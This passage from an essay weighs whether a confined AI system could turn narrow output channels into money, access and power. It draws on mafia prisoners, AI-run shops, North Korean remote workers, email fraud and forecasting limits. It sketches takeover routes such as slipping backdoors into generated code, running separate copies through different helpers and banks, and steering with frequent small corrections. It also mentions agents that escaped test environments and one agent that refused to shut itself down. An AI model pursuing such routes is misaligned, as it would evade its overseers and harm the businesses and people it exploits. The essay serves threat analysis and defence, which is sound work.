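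Italy went further in 1992, when it extended Article 41-bis of its prison law to mafia prisoners after the Sicilian Mafia murdered the judge Giovanni Falcone. A prisoner under 41-bis normally gets one family visit a month, which is recorded and held behind glass, and officials read his letters. The Mafia evidently thought these restrictions would hurt it. In 1993 it bombed Florence, Milan and Rome, and Italian courts later found that one of its aims was to make the state relax them.

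The Mafia's governing commission provides the best evidence that 41-bis works. Its head, Salvatore Riina, went to prison in January 1993 and died there in November 2017. According to prosecutors, the commission didn't properly meet again until May 2018. Riina apparently couldn't run it from his cell, and the Mafia's customs made it hard to replace him while he was alive. The loyalty that helps a prisoner direct an organisation through messages may also paralyse it when he can't send them.

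41-bis was only one of several things that weakened the Mafia in those years. Others included mass arrests and bosses who turned informer. 41-bis also didn't change what Riina wanted. In 2013, hidden microphones recorded him telling another inmate that he wanted a prosecutor dead. The prosecutor survived, and the authorities knew about the threat from the recording.

The American equivalent is *special administrative measures*, which let the Attorney General restrict a federal prisoner's letters, calls, visits and contact with reporters if the prisoner's messages might get people killed. The best-known breach involved Omar Abdel-Rahman, an Egyptian cleric serving life for plotting attacks in New York. In 2000 his lawyer, Lynne Stewart, who had promised in writing to obey the measures, told a Reuters reporter that Abdel-Rahman no longer supported his followers' ceasefire in Egypt. A jury convicted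 her in 2005.

The restrictions failed to stop a message of about one sentence, but the ceasefire held, and prosecutors didn't show that the message led to any attack. Like Öcalan, Abdel-Rahman was a revered leader who got a short statement to the press. The outcomes probably differed because Abdel-Rahman's followers had their own reasons to keep the peace. It is harder to judge how often the restrictions succeed, because a prisoner's silence may mean that they worked or that he had nobody left to command.

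### What an AI would have to build first

These cases show that a narrow channel is not necessarily safe. Limiting an AI to 100 words a month would not by itself prevent it from directing a large organisation. But the organisation has to exist already, and a new, confined AI doesn't have one. The employee at the terminal has no reason to fear it, and nobody outside is waiting for its orders.

The prisoners also built their organisations in person rather than through narrow channels. The PCC's founders lived among the people they recruited, and 13 years passed between its founding and the attacks of 2006. Öcalan led the PKK in person for about two decades. A company that has confined its AI from the start is therefore in a much stronger position than one that lets an agent work freely for five years and then restricts it to a single screen. By then, the staff may trust the agent's instructions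 and have built their routines around them, so a short message could achieve a lot.

A company could also give its AI something like the gang's threat by having it rate employees for promotion. An employee who expects the AI to review her next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it now, just as a dealer who expects to go to jail has a reason to stay on good terms with the gang. The company can remove this threat by ending the AI's role in promotions, which is far easier than reforming a prison system.

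An AI that millions of people consult might instead gain a following through affection, as GPT-4o did among the users who campaigned for its return. Öcalan's case suggests that a leader can direct devoted followers without the power to punish them. But those GPT-4o users had no ranks, records or established habit of acting together on the model's instructions. A public chatbot would need to create these, or find an existing group willing to treat it as a leader.

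Copies of the same model might need much less preparation, because they have had the same training and may respond to a brief signal in the same way without anyone recruiting them. For a company that runs thousands of copies, this may be a closer parallel to the PCC than any following among its users. The company could also investigate it more easily, by sending the same signal to many copies in a test and seeing what they do.

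Unlike a prison, which must let inmates speak privately with their lawyers, the company can read every word its AI sends. That helps if the company can recognise an order and wants to stop it, but the Turkish government knew exactly what Öcalan was asking for and let his message through because it wanted the same thing.

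## Turning small payments, code and hired help into resources

A newly built AI system would have no organisation to command, so it would have to start with something smaller, such as a little money, a program that somebody wants to run, or a stranger who will work for pay. Turning any of these into greater resources takes several steps, and some person or institution can refuse at most of them.

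### Earning and spending money

Suppose the company lets its boxed system sell market reports online and keep the proceeds. The system needs somewhere to put the money, and banks open accounts only for people and registered organisations whose identity they have checked. A cryptocurrency wallet requires no such check, but most large exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into pounds or dollars do. The system must also find customers and earn more than its own computing costs. To spend its profit on a server, it needs a provider who will rent it one without asking many questions.

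Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, have tested the middle steps. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, a version of Claude that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Newer models and better tools later mostly ended the loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

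Even then, Claudius couldn't spend what it earned without a person's help, because Anthropic gave it a web browser but no means of payment. People also stacked the shelves and protected Claudius from its customers. One employee almost got it to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law forbids. Another convinced it, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted on a name for its AI boss, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Under the any-channel argument, an AI could gain resources by persuading people to give them up, but in this shop people persuaded Claudius more often than it persuaded them.

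Andon Labs has since given agents far more resources. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet access, an outdoor seating permit and accounts with wholesalers. In less than a month, it spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required and 3,000 rubber gloves.

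By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. A business like that can't pay for its own AI, let alone wages, rent or more computers.

Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco through an agent called Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna started with $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease on the shop. By August the shop had not made a profit either.

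These losses are weak evidence of what a stronger system could do. Many human owners also lose money on new cafés, and nobody ran a similar one for comparison. Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is less capable than newer models. The vending machine businesses improved a great deal within a year, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, now doubts that people could run them much better. He has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, but he also admits that his agents do best at the simplest businesses.

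The best-known AI fortune came from attention rather than trade. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, ran Truth Terminal, an X account with posts written by a language model. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an anonymous developer launched a cryptocurrency based on a joke the account often repeated. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, fans sent some to its wallet, and within weeks the coin's total market value passed $1 billion.

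This is good evidence that text can attract money from strangers. But Ayrey held the keys to the wallet, so the model couldn't spend anything without him. Most of the coins belonged to other people, and the price later fell by more than 90%. Truth Terminal is famous because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the automated accounts that promoted coins and failed to attract money.

### Writing code that others run

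A system that writes software may gain access without earning any money. Someone has to want the code, a reviewer or an automatic test has to accept it, and it has to run on a machine with useful permissions. If the code does anything beyond its stated purpose, that behavior has to go unnoticed in the logs and survive the next update.

Lack of demand for AI-written code is no longer much of an obstacle. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company's engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

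That volume of code makes review harder. If checking a colleague's daily output took an engineer ten minutes in 2024, it would now take seven and a half hours. Engineers must therefore read less carefully or leave much of the checking to other programs. Ordinary tests may miss a deliberate addition, such as the code that makes the payroll program also send out the salary file.

Still, a system can write nearly all of a company's code without having much power over the company. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor, produces almost every instruction that a computer runs, but it has no influence of its own because it translates what people give it. In 1984, however, the programmer Ken Thompson explained how someone could alter a compiler to plant a back door in the login program. The share of code that Claude writes measures how much harm it could do if it had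 such an aim and nobody caught it.

Permissions are a more dependable obstacle than review. If the employee runs a script copied from the boxed system, the script can do only what her account allows, unless it exploits a flaw in the surrounding software. Such flaws exist, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents left test environments and entered other systems. An agent that can run code and see the result can find a flaw much more easily than a system that must wait for somebody to copy its text.

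### Paying people to act

To get something done in the physical world, an AI has to find a worker, convince them that the job is real, and arrange payment. It must then check work it can't see directly, and the worker may quit or tell someone.

AI agents have found workers easily. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that when the café needed a barista, its agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Luna hired two full-time workers for its shop. But Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so neither agent could have hired anyone this way without a company to employ them. Claudius had no such arrangement. When someone reported thefts from its fridge, it offered him $10 an hour to work as a security officer, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ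 people and that the wage was below California's minimum.

Luna had more trouble supervising workers than recruiting them. It could watch the shop through security cameras, and it had written an attendance policy, but it lost track of the policy while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

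Another Andon agent, Vendo, had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent it requests. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests that newer agents are harder to fool than Claudius was. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. Agents will probably get better at this, but for now they would struggle badly with a plan that depends on many helpers doing the right things in the right order.

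### North Korea's remote workers

People have already combined payments, code and hired help without appearing in person. North Korea sends skilled programmers abroad, or trains them at home, to take remote jobs under false identities. They write code for a salary and pay helpers in their employers' countries.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, an April 2026 press release, describes how one group got past each obstacle:

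| Step | Obstacle | The group's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Getting hired | Employers check identities | Use the identities of more than 80 Americans |
| Receiving a work laptop | Employers send it to a US address | Pay Americans to keep it at home |
| Doing the job | The worker is overseas | Attach devices that let him control the laptop remotely |
| Getting paid | Employers and banks expect a US business | Set up shell companies with bank accounts |
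| Moving the money | It has to leave the country | Transfer it to partners overseas |

The group ran from about 2021 until October 2024, placed workers in more than 100 US companies and brought in over $5 million. Its American helpers received nearly $700,000. The jobs also gave workers access to source code, and one person overseas got into a defence contractor's files, including export-controlled technical data. The any-channel argument predicts this growth in access, from a job application to a login to files the employer would not have sold.

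The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the total revenue of North Korea (DPRK) from all such groups at nearly $800 million in 2024. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year.

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), which reviews the findings of an 11-nation monitoring team, gives typical earnings of $3,500 to $10,000 a month. At those rates, the annual total would require between 3,000 and 19,000 workers. The money therefore comes mainly from many ordinary salaries, and doubling it would require placing about twice as many workers. An AI could copy itself instead of training programmers, but each copy would still need an identity, a bank account and perhaps space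 in someone's home.

Getting money can also be easier than using it. In 2024 thieves who were probably North Korean IT workers exploited the code of an online game called Munchables and took cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million, but then struggled to move it off its original network. 38 North infers that the thieves knew more about writing such code than about laundering money.

The helpers were another weak point. In October 2024 investigators searched eight places and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The two Americans in the press release were sentenced to nine years and nearly eight years in prison, and the Justice Department said in another announcement that eight such laptop hosts had been sentenced within five months. Eight other defendants from the first group were still free. An AI might likewise be out of reach while its helpers went to prison, but it would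 have to replace them, and each conviction would make the next recruit more expensive or more careful.

These workers are a better precedent for an AI than the gang leaders are, because most of their employers dealt with them only online. But they had the support of a government that trained them and had contacts abroad. Over years of work they brought in a lot of money and some valuable files, but they did not take control of the companies that employed them.

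### Fraud by email

Criminals who practise *business email compromise* get into a genuine business email account, or imitate one, and ask someone who normally sends payments to pay them. A typical message might say that a supplier has changed banks. Fifty words of English carry about 165 to 360 bits, and an eight-digit account number adds 27 more. The criminal doesn't need authority to make payments because the recipient already has it.

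Such small messages can move large sums. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 each. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) puts worldwide losses between October 2013 and December 2023 at $55.5 billion, including money criminals tried but failed to steal. PPC Land reports that victims linked only about $30 million of the 2025 losses, or 1%, to AI, though this is probably too low because many victims wouldn't know AI was used.

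A fraudster needs an account to receive the money and someone to empty it before a bank freezes it. An unwitting person can provide both. In March 2025 a buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to what seemed to be the title company handling a property sale. The receiving account belonged to a victim of another scam, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Yudkowsky's protein example relies on a similar helper, who mixes the ingredients without knowing what they will make.

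A delay at this point often defeats the fraud. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases of various kinds of fraud, and the banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. However, the FBI starts this process only for some reports, and money stolen months earlier has usually gone. Calling the supplier on a known number prevents much of this fraud, as does requiring a second employee to approve new accounts.

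### Friction outside the system

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from obstacles like these. They argue that a long causal chain separates an increase in AI capability from its impact on society, and that people can intervene at each stage. Developers must turn a model into a product, users must learn what to do with it, and organisations and laws may have to change before it makes much difference. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

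The shops illustrate their point about limits outside the system. Better reasoning would not have given Claudius a way to pay, and a cleverer Mona would still need people to make the coffee. Even Petersson, who expects AI to be smarter than people within two or three years, thinks AI will need about two years to be ready to replace the staff of a company like Walmart and five in health care. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to regulation and physical unpredictability, not a lack of intelligence.

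The objection is weaker against a system that can choose where to act. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly explain why a technology takes a long time to spread through a whole economy, including its most cautious institutions. A system seeking money or access can ignore those institutions and look for careless ones. North Korea's workers did this by applying to industries with weak checks on new staff. If 99 in 100 employers checked every applicant properly, someone who applied to 1,000 employers would still find about ten that didn't.

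People can also decide to reduce friction. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI systems are external "and should be", so their thesis is partly advice. Anthropic denied Claudius a means of payment, but a few months later Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card. Luna didn't have to overcome the limit, because its owners removed it to see what Luna would do. Businesses that want to save staff time have a stronger motive than Andon Labs did to give an AI system a card.

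### Growth with a chance of being stopped

Whether small gains can add up to a large one depends on how fast they grow and how often someone stops them. Suppose each round of activity, perhaps a month of trading, adds 10% to a system's resources but carries a 5% chance that someone shuts the attempt down and takes everything. On average, resources then grow by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, per round.

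After 50 rounds, the average outcome is 1.045⁵⁰, or about nine times the starting amount. But only 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of attempts are expected to get through all 50 rounds, and the rest are stopped and left with nothing. The average comes entirely from the attempts that survive, each of which ends with 117 times the starting amount. More than half of all attempts end within 14 rounds.

A modest change in the risk makes a large difference:

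| Chance of shutdown per round | Still running after 50 rounds | Average outcome (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 117 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 9.0 |
| 9.1% | 0.85% | 1.0 |
| 12% | 0.17% | 0.2 |

If the risk per round is above about 9.1%, the average shrinks. At 12%, it falls to a fifth of the starting amount after 50 rounds, and only one attempt in 600 is still running. Friction can also make the average shrink by slowing growth. If each round added 5% instead of 10%, the average after 50 rounds would be slightly less than the starting amount, even with the original 5% risk.

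Even after growing 117-fold, a system that began with $1,000 would have only $117,000. Reaching $1 billion at the same rate would take 145 rounds, and about one attempt in 1,700 would last that long. A billion dollars would still be far from decisive power, since many people and companies have more and can't defeat a government.

Defenders of the any-channel argument would object to the constant 5% chance of shutdown. They think each gain makes the next one easier, and a richer system might use its money to hide better or to keep backup copies. If the chance started at 5% but fell by a tenth of its value each round, about 60% of attempts would survive all 50 rounds. But a larger operation has more customers, helpers and bank records, any of which could give it away. If the chance rose by a tenth of its value each round, shutdown would be certain by the 33rd. A small difference in how risk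 changes with size therefore matters more than the starting risk, and nobody has yet measured how risk changes with size for AI systems.

Shutdown in this model means that someone who controls the machines or the money uses that control. When a *Fortune* journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused, but Andon Labs could still have switched it off.

#### Thirty copies

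An AI system could also make many attempts at once. If each of 30 copies has a 7.7% chance of lasting 50 rounds, and the copies succeed or fail independently, there is about a 91% chance that at least one lasts (1 − 0.923³⁰). This is a serious reason not to be reassured when most attempts fail.

The calculation fails if catching one copy helps people catch the others. In April 2025 an email fraud led a city government in Oregon to send over $6 million to the same bank account that had received the Missouri buyer's $1.3 million. Because of the first theft, the receiving bank already knew about the account, so it alerted the bank in Oregon, which recalled the payment. North Korea's workers had the same problem on a larger scale. One Justice Department operation across 16 states led to the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers.

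Copies of one AI model would probably have even more in common than these workers. They might write in a similar style, choose the same hosting firms and make the same mistakes, so a bank that learned to recognise one could search its records for the rest. If they ran on the developer's computers, the developer could stop all 30 at once.

Even weak links between copies matter. If only one detection in ten leads investigators to every other copy, the chance that any of the 30 copies survives 50 rounds falls from 91% to about 5%, which is lower than the 7.7% chance for a single copy by itself. With 30 copies there are many more detections, and a single detection that exposes the rest ends the whole effort.

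A careful system could try to keep its copies separate by giving them different helpers, banks and hosting firms, and never letting them communicate. That would cost more and leave any surviving copy with only its own money. To pool resources, the copies would have to send each other payments or messages, which investigators could trace from one copy to the next.

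## Unpredictable societies as a limit on long-range plans

A system that kept its copies separate and its accounts open would still need its actions to have the effects it intended, perhaps years later and through the choices of thousands of strangers. Premise 2 of the any-channel argument, that a capable system can choose outputs that win it more access, is harder to defend the longer the delay between the output and the gain. Some critics think extra intelligence hardly helps beyond a certain delay, and they often compare society to the weather.

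### Small errors that grow

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the problem when he ran a computer simulation of the weather twice from slightly different starting points. According to the American Physical Society, he expected the difference to matter about as much as a small puff of wind, but the two simulations ended up with completely different weather. A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow like this.

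The growth is roughly exponential at first. If errors double every d days, a forecaster who starts with an error e and can tolerate an error E has useful foresight for T days, where:

T = d × log₂(E / e)

Better data make e smaller, but they extend the forecast only slightly because its length depends on the logarithm of e. If errors double every two days, data a thousand times more precise add about 20 days (2 × log₂ 1,000), and data a million times more precise add only about 40. Better reasoning can't extend the forecast further, because the formula already assumes that the forecaster knows the system's laws perfectly and applies them without error.

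The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that, by Lorenz's account, errors about low-pressure systems double about every three days, while errors about the individual clouds inside them double faster. Measuring the clouds therefore extends the forecast by less than measuring the large systems did, and measuring the eddies inside the clouds would presumably extend it by even less. If the first halving of the error added three days and each further halving added half as much as the last, the total gain would never reach six days, however good the instruments were.

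Meteorologists have long put the limit on useful weather forecasts at about two weeks, a figure extrapolated from a 1966 report that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasts that remained useful for at least 33 days after a machine-learning system adjusted the starting data. These were forecasts of past weather, so the system could use later observations that a real forecaster wouldn't have. The adjusted data helped a second weather model less, which suggests that some of the adjustment only corrected the first model's bias. Even so, the accepted limit may have been too short, and people could similarly underestimate what a far more capable system can predict.

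Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that if one flap can do this, so can the butterfly's other flaps, and that a flap could just as well prevent a tornado. The butterfly's influence therefore gives it no power, because it can't tell which flap will have which effect. Similarly, one sentence from the boxed system might change a country's history over thirty years. This would support premise 1, that outputs change the world, but the system could not have chosen the sentence to bring about that change.

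### Less reward for skill at longer range

Barak and Edelman built their 2022 essay around the idea that society's unpredictability limits long-range plans. They claim that society is full of people who are hard to predict and is sensitive to small differences, much like a chaotic system, though they don't claim it is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. They argue that as the horizon lengthens, even the best forecast gets worse until it is no better than a simple rule. For example, an elaborate model easily beats the historical average at predicting tomorrow's temperature, but it can do little better than the average for a particular day next year.

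Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions so uncertain that a sophisticated model does no better than chance. Effort helps most on the questions in between, where Barak and Edelman also expect AI to have its main advantage. An AI engineer, whose work others can test when it is finished, might easily outperform a human engineer without AI tools. An AI chief executive choosing a ten-year strategy would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

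Barak and Edelman have another reason, which concerns training. *Reinforcement learning* improves a system by rewarding good results. If the reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and any action may lead to a dead end, the system seldom reaches a reward to learn from. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps. This obstacle has turned out to be less severe than they suggested when they wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among four drivers of AI progress that have all kept working.

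Finally, Barak and Edelman consider the AI's opponents by imagining two rival firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. Both can use equally good AI for engineering, hacking and research, so the second firm's only advantage is its strategist, and the horizon argument implies that this advantage is small. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI with long-term goals would have no insurmountable advantage over people who use AI for short-term tasks. They add that people may be able to extract the useful short-term parts of a long-term system. For example, the chess program Stockfish uses some ideas from AlphaZero and now beats programs trained the way AlphaZero was.

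Chess also provides the best counterexample. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that the human would now presumably add nothing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* dates the change to around 2013. If the same happened in business strategy, the two firms' AIs would be competing with each other, and the first firm would depend on its own AI being loyal. Barak and Edelman would reply that business is much less predictable than chess, so the human loses less by keeping control. But the first firm might still lose if it takes days to approve a decision that its rival makes in minutes.

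### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's scores in army entrance examinations. The table gives each group's average score in standard deviations above the mean, along with average yearly earnings in thousands of kronor:

| Occupation | Score above the mean | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
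| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The leaders, whose jobs require the longest planning, scored lower than the professionals but earned more. If quick information processing were the key to leading a company or a country, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They grant that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt that firms paying such high salaries would overlook that advantage.

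Chief executives' scores in the table increase with company size, and larger companies presumably need plans that involve more people and more time. This is some evidence against a limit on long-range plans.

A trait can also be important even when leaders' average score on it is modest, because boards and voters reward ambition, charm, experience and connections as well. Suppose that success as a leader depended equally on sixteen unrelated traits, including intelligence, and that companies hired only from the top 0.1% of men on all sixteen combined. Those men would average just 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies.

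In this example, a man who was average in the other fifteen traits would need an intelligence score more than 13 standard deviations above the mean to match the typical chief executive. Barak and Edelman could fairly cite this as support, since only an enormous advantage in one trait makes up for being average in the rest. But an AI might have such a score, though no human does, and we can't infer from data on Swedish men what happens that far outside the human range.

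A commenter on the essay also questioned whether leaders plan further ahead than engineers and scientists. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many chief executives worry mostly about the next quarter.

### Hit songs, family lives and national borders

Experiments on social prediction are better evidence than leaders' test scores. In the Music Lab experiment (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), visitors to a website could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Most visitors were divided into separate groups and could see how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. This let the researchers watch the same songs compete several times from the same start.

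Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, as judged by visitors who saw no totals, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. When the researchers made the totals more prominent, success became more unequal and less predictable. Someone who knew everything about the songs could have avoided the worst ones but could not have reliably predicted the hit.

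In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, Salganik and many colleagues gave research teams detailed survey records of American families from a child's birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict outcomes when the child was fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Even the best predictions were poor, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model that used a few facts about each family. This small gain from sophisticated methods over a simple one fits Barak and Edelman's picture well. However, an AI that read a family's messages every day would know many things that the surveys didn't cover.

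Predictability also depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and a planner could likewise rely on slow processes and avoid depending on sudden events.

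Evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years, and that writers on both sides tend to pick old forecasts that suit their case.

### AI against expert forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained humans, especially teams, at geopolitical forecasting. As they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they think human experts are already close to the *irreducible error*, the error that remains however well anyone reasons from the available data. This limit can change, since better polling, for example, makes elections easier to forecast. But they don't think forecasting is like chess, where a huge amount of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

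*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that we can't tell how random the world is with our limited understanding. Scientists' predictions of protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. People could have mistaken that human limit for a natural one.

The most direct test so far comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team made up of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

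| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have therefore caught up with the professionals but not overtaken them. In summer 2026 the gap was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. On a leaderboard of individuals, professionals still took the top four places, though they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, but one tournament win is weaker evidence than a series of matches between the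 same kinds of team.

A second comparison also points to a tie. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records at predicting world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on the newer questions.

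Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work and update in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is a good one when the claim is about teams.

Good Judgment also worries that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copies the price will be accurate, but its forecasts will contain no information that its opponents can't look up.

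Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, although *AI is Not Normal Technology* says events are already falsifying it. The next few seasons will test it better. If people are close to the limit, the bots should level off at about the professionals' standard. The small change between spring and summer 2026 fits that, but it also fits slow improvement. If the bots clearly beat the professionals over several seasons, particularly on geopolitical questions, that would refute the prediction.

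One reason to expect such a win is how much AI forecasters read, which changed de Neufville's mind about them (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with a forecasting company whose agent studied Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a human team with AI research assistants would have the same facts.

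Experts also don't seem close to the limit of what can be predicted on every subject. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI researchers, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had access to the same public trends but drew worse conclusions from them. However, Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

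#### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

A planner needs to forecast how its actions would change what happens, which these contests mostly don't test. The boxed system, for example, has to estimate how a particular report would change the chance that the company buys more servers, not just how likely the company is to buy them.

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on *conditional* questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The test was about a year old by then, and the experts he spoke to thought AI had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions.

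Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Companies that buy servers may tend to grow, but perhaps only because managers buy servers when they expect growth. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. A system in the real world can't replay history, but one that advises thousands of similar companies could give them different advice and compare the results.

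### Steering without a long forecast

A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C through a winter whose weather nobody could have forecast, because it repeatedly measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off. A ship's pilot likewise doesn't predict every gust and current on the way into harbour. The pilot knows where the ship should end up and keeps adjusting the rudder to get it there, without planning every detail of the route.

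Frequent correction largely prevents errors from growing exponentially. Suppose a plan goes off course by one unit and the deviation doubles every two days. After 20 days without correction, it has grown to 1,024 units. A planner who brings it back to one unit every two days keeps it from exceeding two units, and can continue for years without predicting more than two days ahead.

Steering is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman's argument because it turns one long plan into a series of short tasks, and they expect AI to excel at short tasks. An AI with a long-term aim wouldn't need a brilliant ten-year strategy if it could keep finding a good next step. Their point about opponents still applies, because people with AI tools can steer too, and could make it hard for the AI to reach its aim by repeatedly undoing its progress.

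Steering also requires regular opportunities to act and regular information. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, the planner in this example needs at least one new bit every two days. That is very little, but many things in a society can go wrong independently, and each needs its own bits. The boxed system learns about the world only through the employee. If she consults it once a month and never mentions what became of its last report, it has almost no information to steer by. This protection would also leave her company with worse advice, since an honest adviser needs the same feedback to learn from its mistakes.

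A planner can also make many attempts and abandon the ones that fail. Nobody could have predicted the Music Lab's hit, but a record company can release sixty songs and spend its advertising budget on whichever one starts to sell. This works for songs because a flop costs little and doesn't make listeners suspicious of the next one. But if an AI system tries to get a password from a company and fails, the company may investigate every other request the system has made.

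Money, access and sympathetic contacts are useful in most circumstances, so a system that wanted power could collect them without knowing how it would use them, then wait for an opportunity. It would only need to predict that they would keep their value. They usually do, although a company can quickly cancel a login and a court can freeze an account. The system's rivals have reason to collect them too, so this strategy alone doesn't put it ahead.

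### Which takeover plans remain possible

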